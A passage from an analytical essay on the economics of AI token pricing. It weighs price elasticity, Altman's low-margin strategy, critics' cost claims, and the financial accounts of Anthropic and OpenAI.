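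| | Tokens sold | Revenue | Cost of serving | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 trillion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| After, elasticity of 1 | 133 trillion | $200 million | $133 million | $67 million |
| After, elasticity of 2 | 178 trillion | $267 million | $178 million | $89 million |
| After, sales double | 200 trillion | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million |

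With an elasticity of 2, revenue grows by a third but profit still falls, because the provider now keeps 50 cents on each million tokens instead of a dollar. It would have to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same profit. The price cut does less harm if serving costs fall too. If they fell by 25%, an elasticity of 1 would be enough to keep profit at $100 million.

Estimates of the price elasticity of demand are rough. The Economic Observer puts it at around 1 in the short run and warns that providers without an especially attractive product should be careful with price cuts. Altman thinks it is higher. He said in April that demand "goes up more than linearly" as the price of intelligence falls, and that it is effectively unlimited at a low enough price. Both could be right, since a company can't redesign its work around cheaper tokens in a month but may well do so in two years.

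Anthropic's third-quarter totals don't show whether customers would have bought nearly as much at the old prices. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion even after the $600 million lost to lower prices, so additional use was worth about $6 billion. If the price elasticity of demand were 1, the price cuts would account for only about a tenth of that, and the rest would have come from new customers, better agents and other changes at the time.

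Revenue doesn't always grow when lower prices lead customers to use more. *Sam Altman's Explanation*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, gives the example of Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines. As the cost of sequencing fell, Illumina's customers sequenced much more, but not enough to make up for lower prices. The newsletter expected Illumina's revenue in 2026 to be about the same as in 2021. People in the AI business often cite a similar increase in use, the Jevons paradox, in which using coal more efficiently led Britain to burn more of it.

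### Altman's low-margin business

Altman has said he would be happy for OpenAI to be "forever low margin" as long as it was huge and growing fast. He was speaking on stage with Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, at Stripe's annual conference. Stripe posted the interview, *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), on 19 May, but Collison calls it day 119 of the year, so they spoke on 29 April, seven weeks after the BlackRock summit. A summary published with the transcript describes low margins as an aim, but Altman's remark was closer to a trade he was willing to make. He added that he didn't yet know exactly how to get there.

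Altman gave two reasons. First, high margins would be hard to get anyway because customers switch so easily. He had just watched people move from a competitor's coding product to OpenAI's, and he expected smarter agents to make switching even easier, since a customer can tell the agent to do the work. Second, he wanted OpenAI to resemble Stripe, which earns more when its customers do. He imagined supplying "an intelligence meter" that companies could build on.

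The comparison with Stripe is weaker than it sounds. Stripe takes a percentage of each payment, so a customer that sells nothing pays it almost nothing, but OpenAI charges for every token, even when a customer's agent spends all night repeating the same failed steps. A commission on results would align OpenAI's interests with its customers' in the way Altman described, whereas charging by the token does so only when the tokens turn out to be useful.

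Thin margins are also riskier for a company with large fixed commitments. Electricity suppliers can often operate on them because demand is steady and customers have few alternatives. Altman said that OpenAI had signed 20-year agreements for power and land but could foresee its products clearly for about two years. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $895 billion, nearly all on computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. But many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

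### Do prices cover costs?

In *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense*, written in April when GitHub announced its move to token billing, Zitron says that subscribers to AI services could use between $8 and $13.50 worth of tokens for each dollar they paid. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that in early 2023 GitHub was losing an average of more than $20 a month on each user of its $10 coding assistant. He argues that flat fees exist to hide the true cost. Like Altman, he expects token billing to spread, and he thinks most subscriptions will have to adopt it. But he expects the change to end in disaster, with many customers giving up on AI when they see the real price.

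His figures show that heavy users got a bargain, but list prices include a margin, so providers may not be losing money on the tokens they sell. The same caution applies to SemiAnalysis's estimate that a $200 ChatGPT plan could cost OpenAI $14,000 a month if someone used it to the limit. Tangermann's *OpenAI Is Taking the “Crack Cocaine” Approach to Pricing* repeats the estimate as a cost, but a number that large looks more like the API price of the same tokens, and few subscribers come near the limit. The more serious worry, which Tangermann also raises, is that a price war may force providers to lower their prices just when they need to raise them.

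Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence against the strong version of Zitron's case. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on computing, including computing for research, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. PitchBook (2026), working from computing data before the filing, had estimated a gross margin of about 44%, which implies a cost of 56 cents per dollar. The two estimates must measure different things, and PitchBook's is close to the result of charging all of Anthropic's computing against revenue. By either estimate, Anthropic sells tokens for more than they cost to produce.

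Anthropic as a whole was near break-even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also spent $5 billion on computing rented at short notice, at well above its usual rates, because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand.

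OpenAI's 2025 accounts give the sceptics more evidence. Enterprise DNA reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion for costs directly tied to revenue, less than half of what it took in. Research and development alone cost $6 billion more than its revenue. Altman argues, in a podcast that MBI Deep Dives quotes, that income from running models will eventually exceed the cost of training them, and that OpenAI would be profitable much sooner if it weren't increasing its training budget so fast.

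MBI Deep Dives objects that every other provider has the same plan. Google can pay for training out of its other profits, so its best strategy may be to keep token prices too low for its rivals to fund training from their own profits. Rivals can't avoid this problem by training less. If Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter, a few months of less popular models were enough to slow even Anthropic. A provider that has to replace its models every few months should count training as a running cost, and by that measure OpenAI sold most of its tokens in 2025 at a loss.
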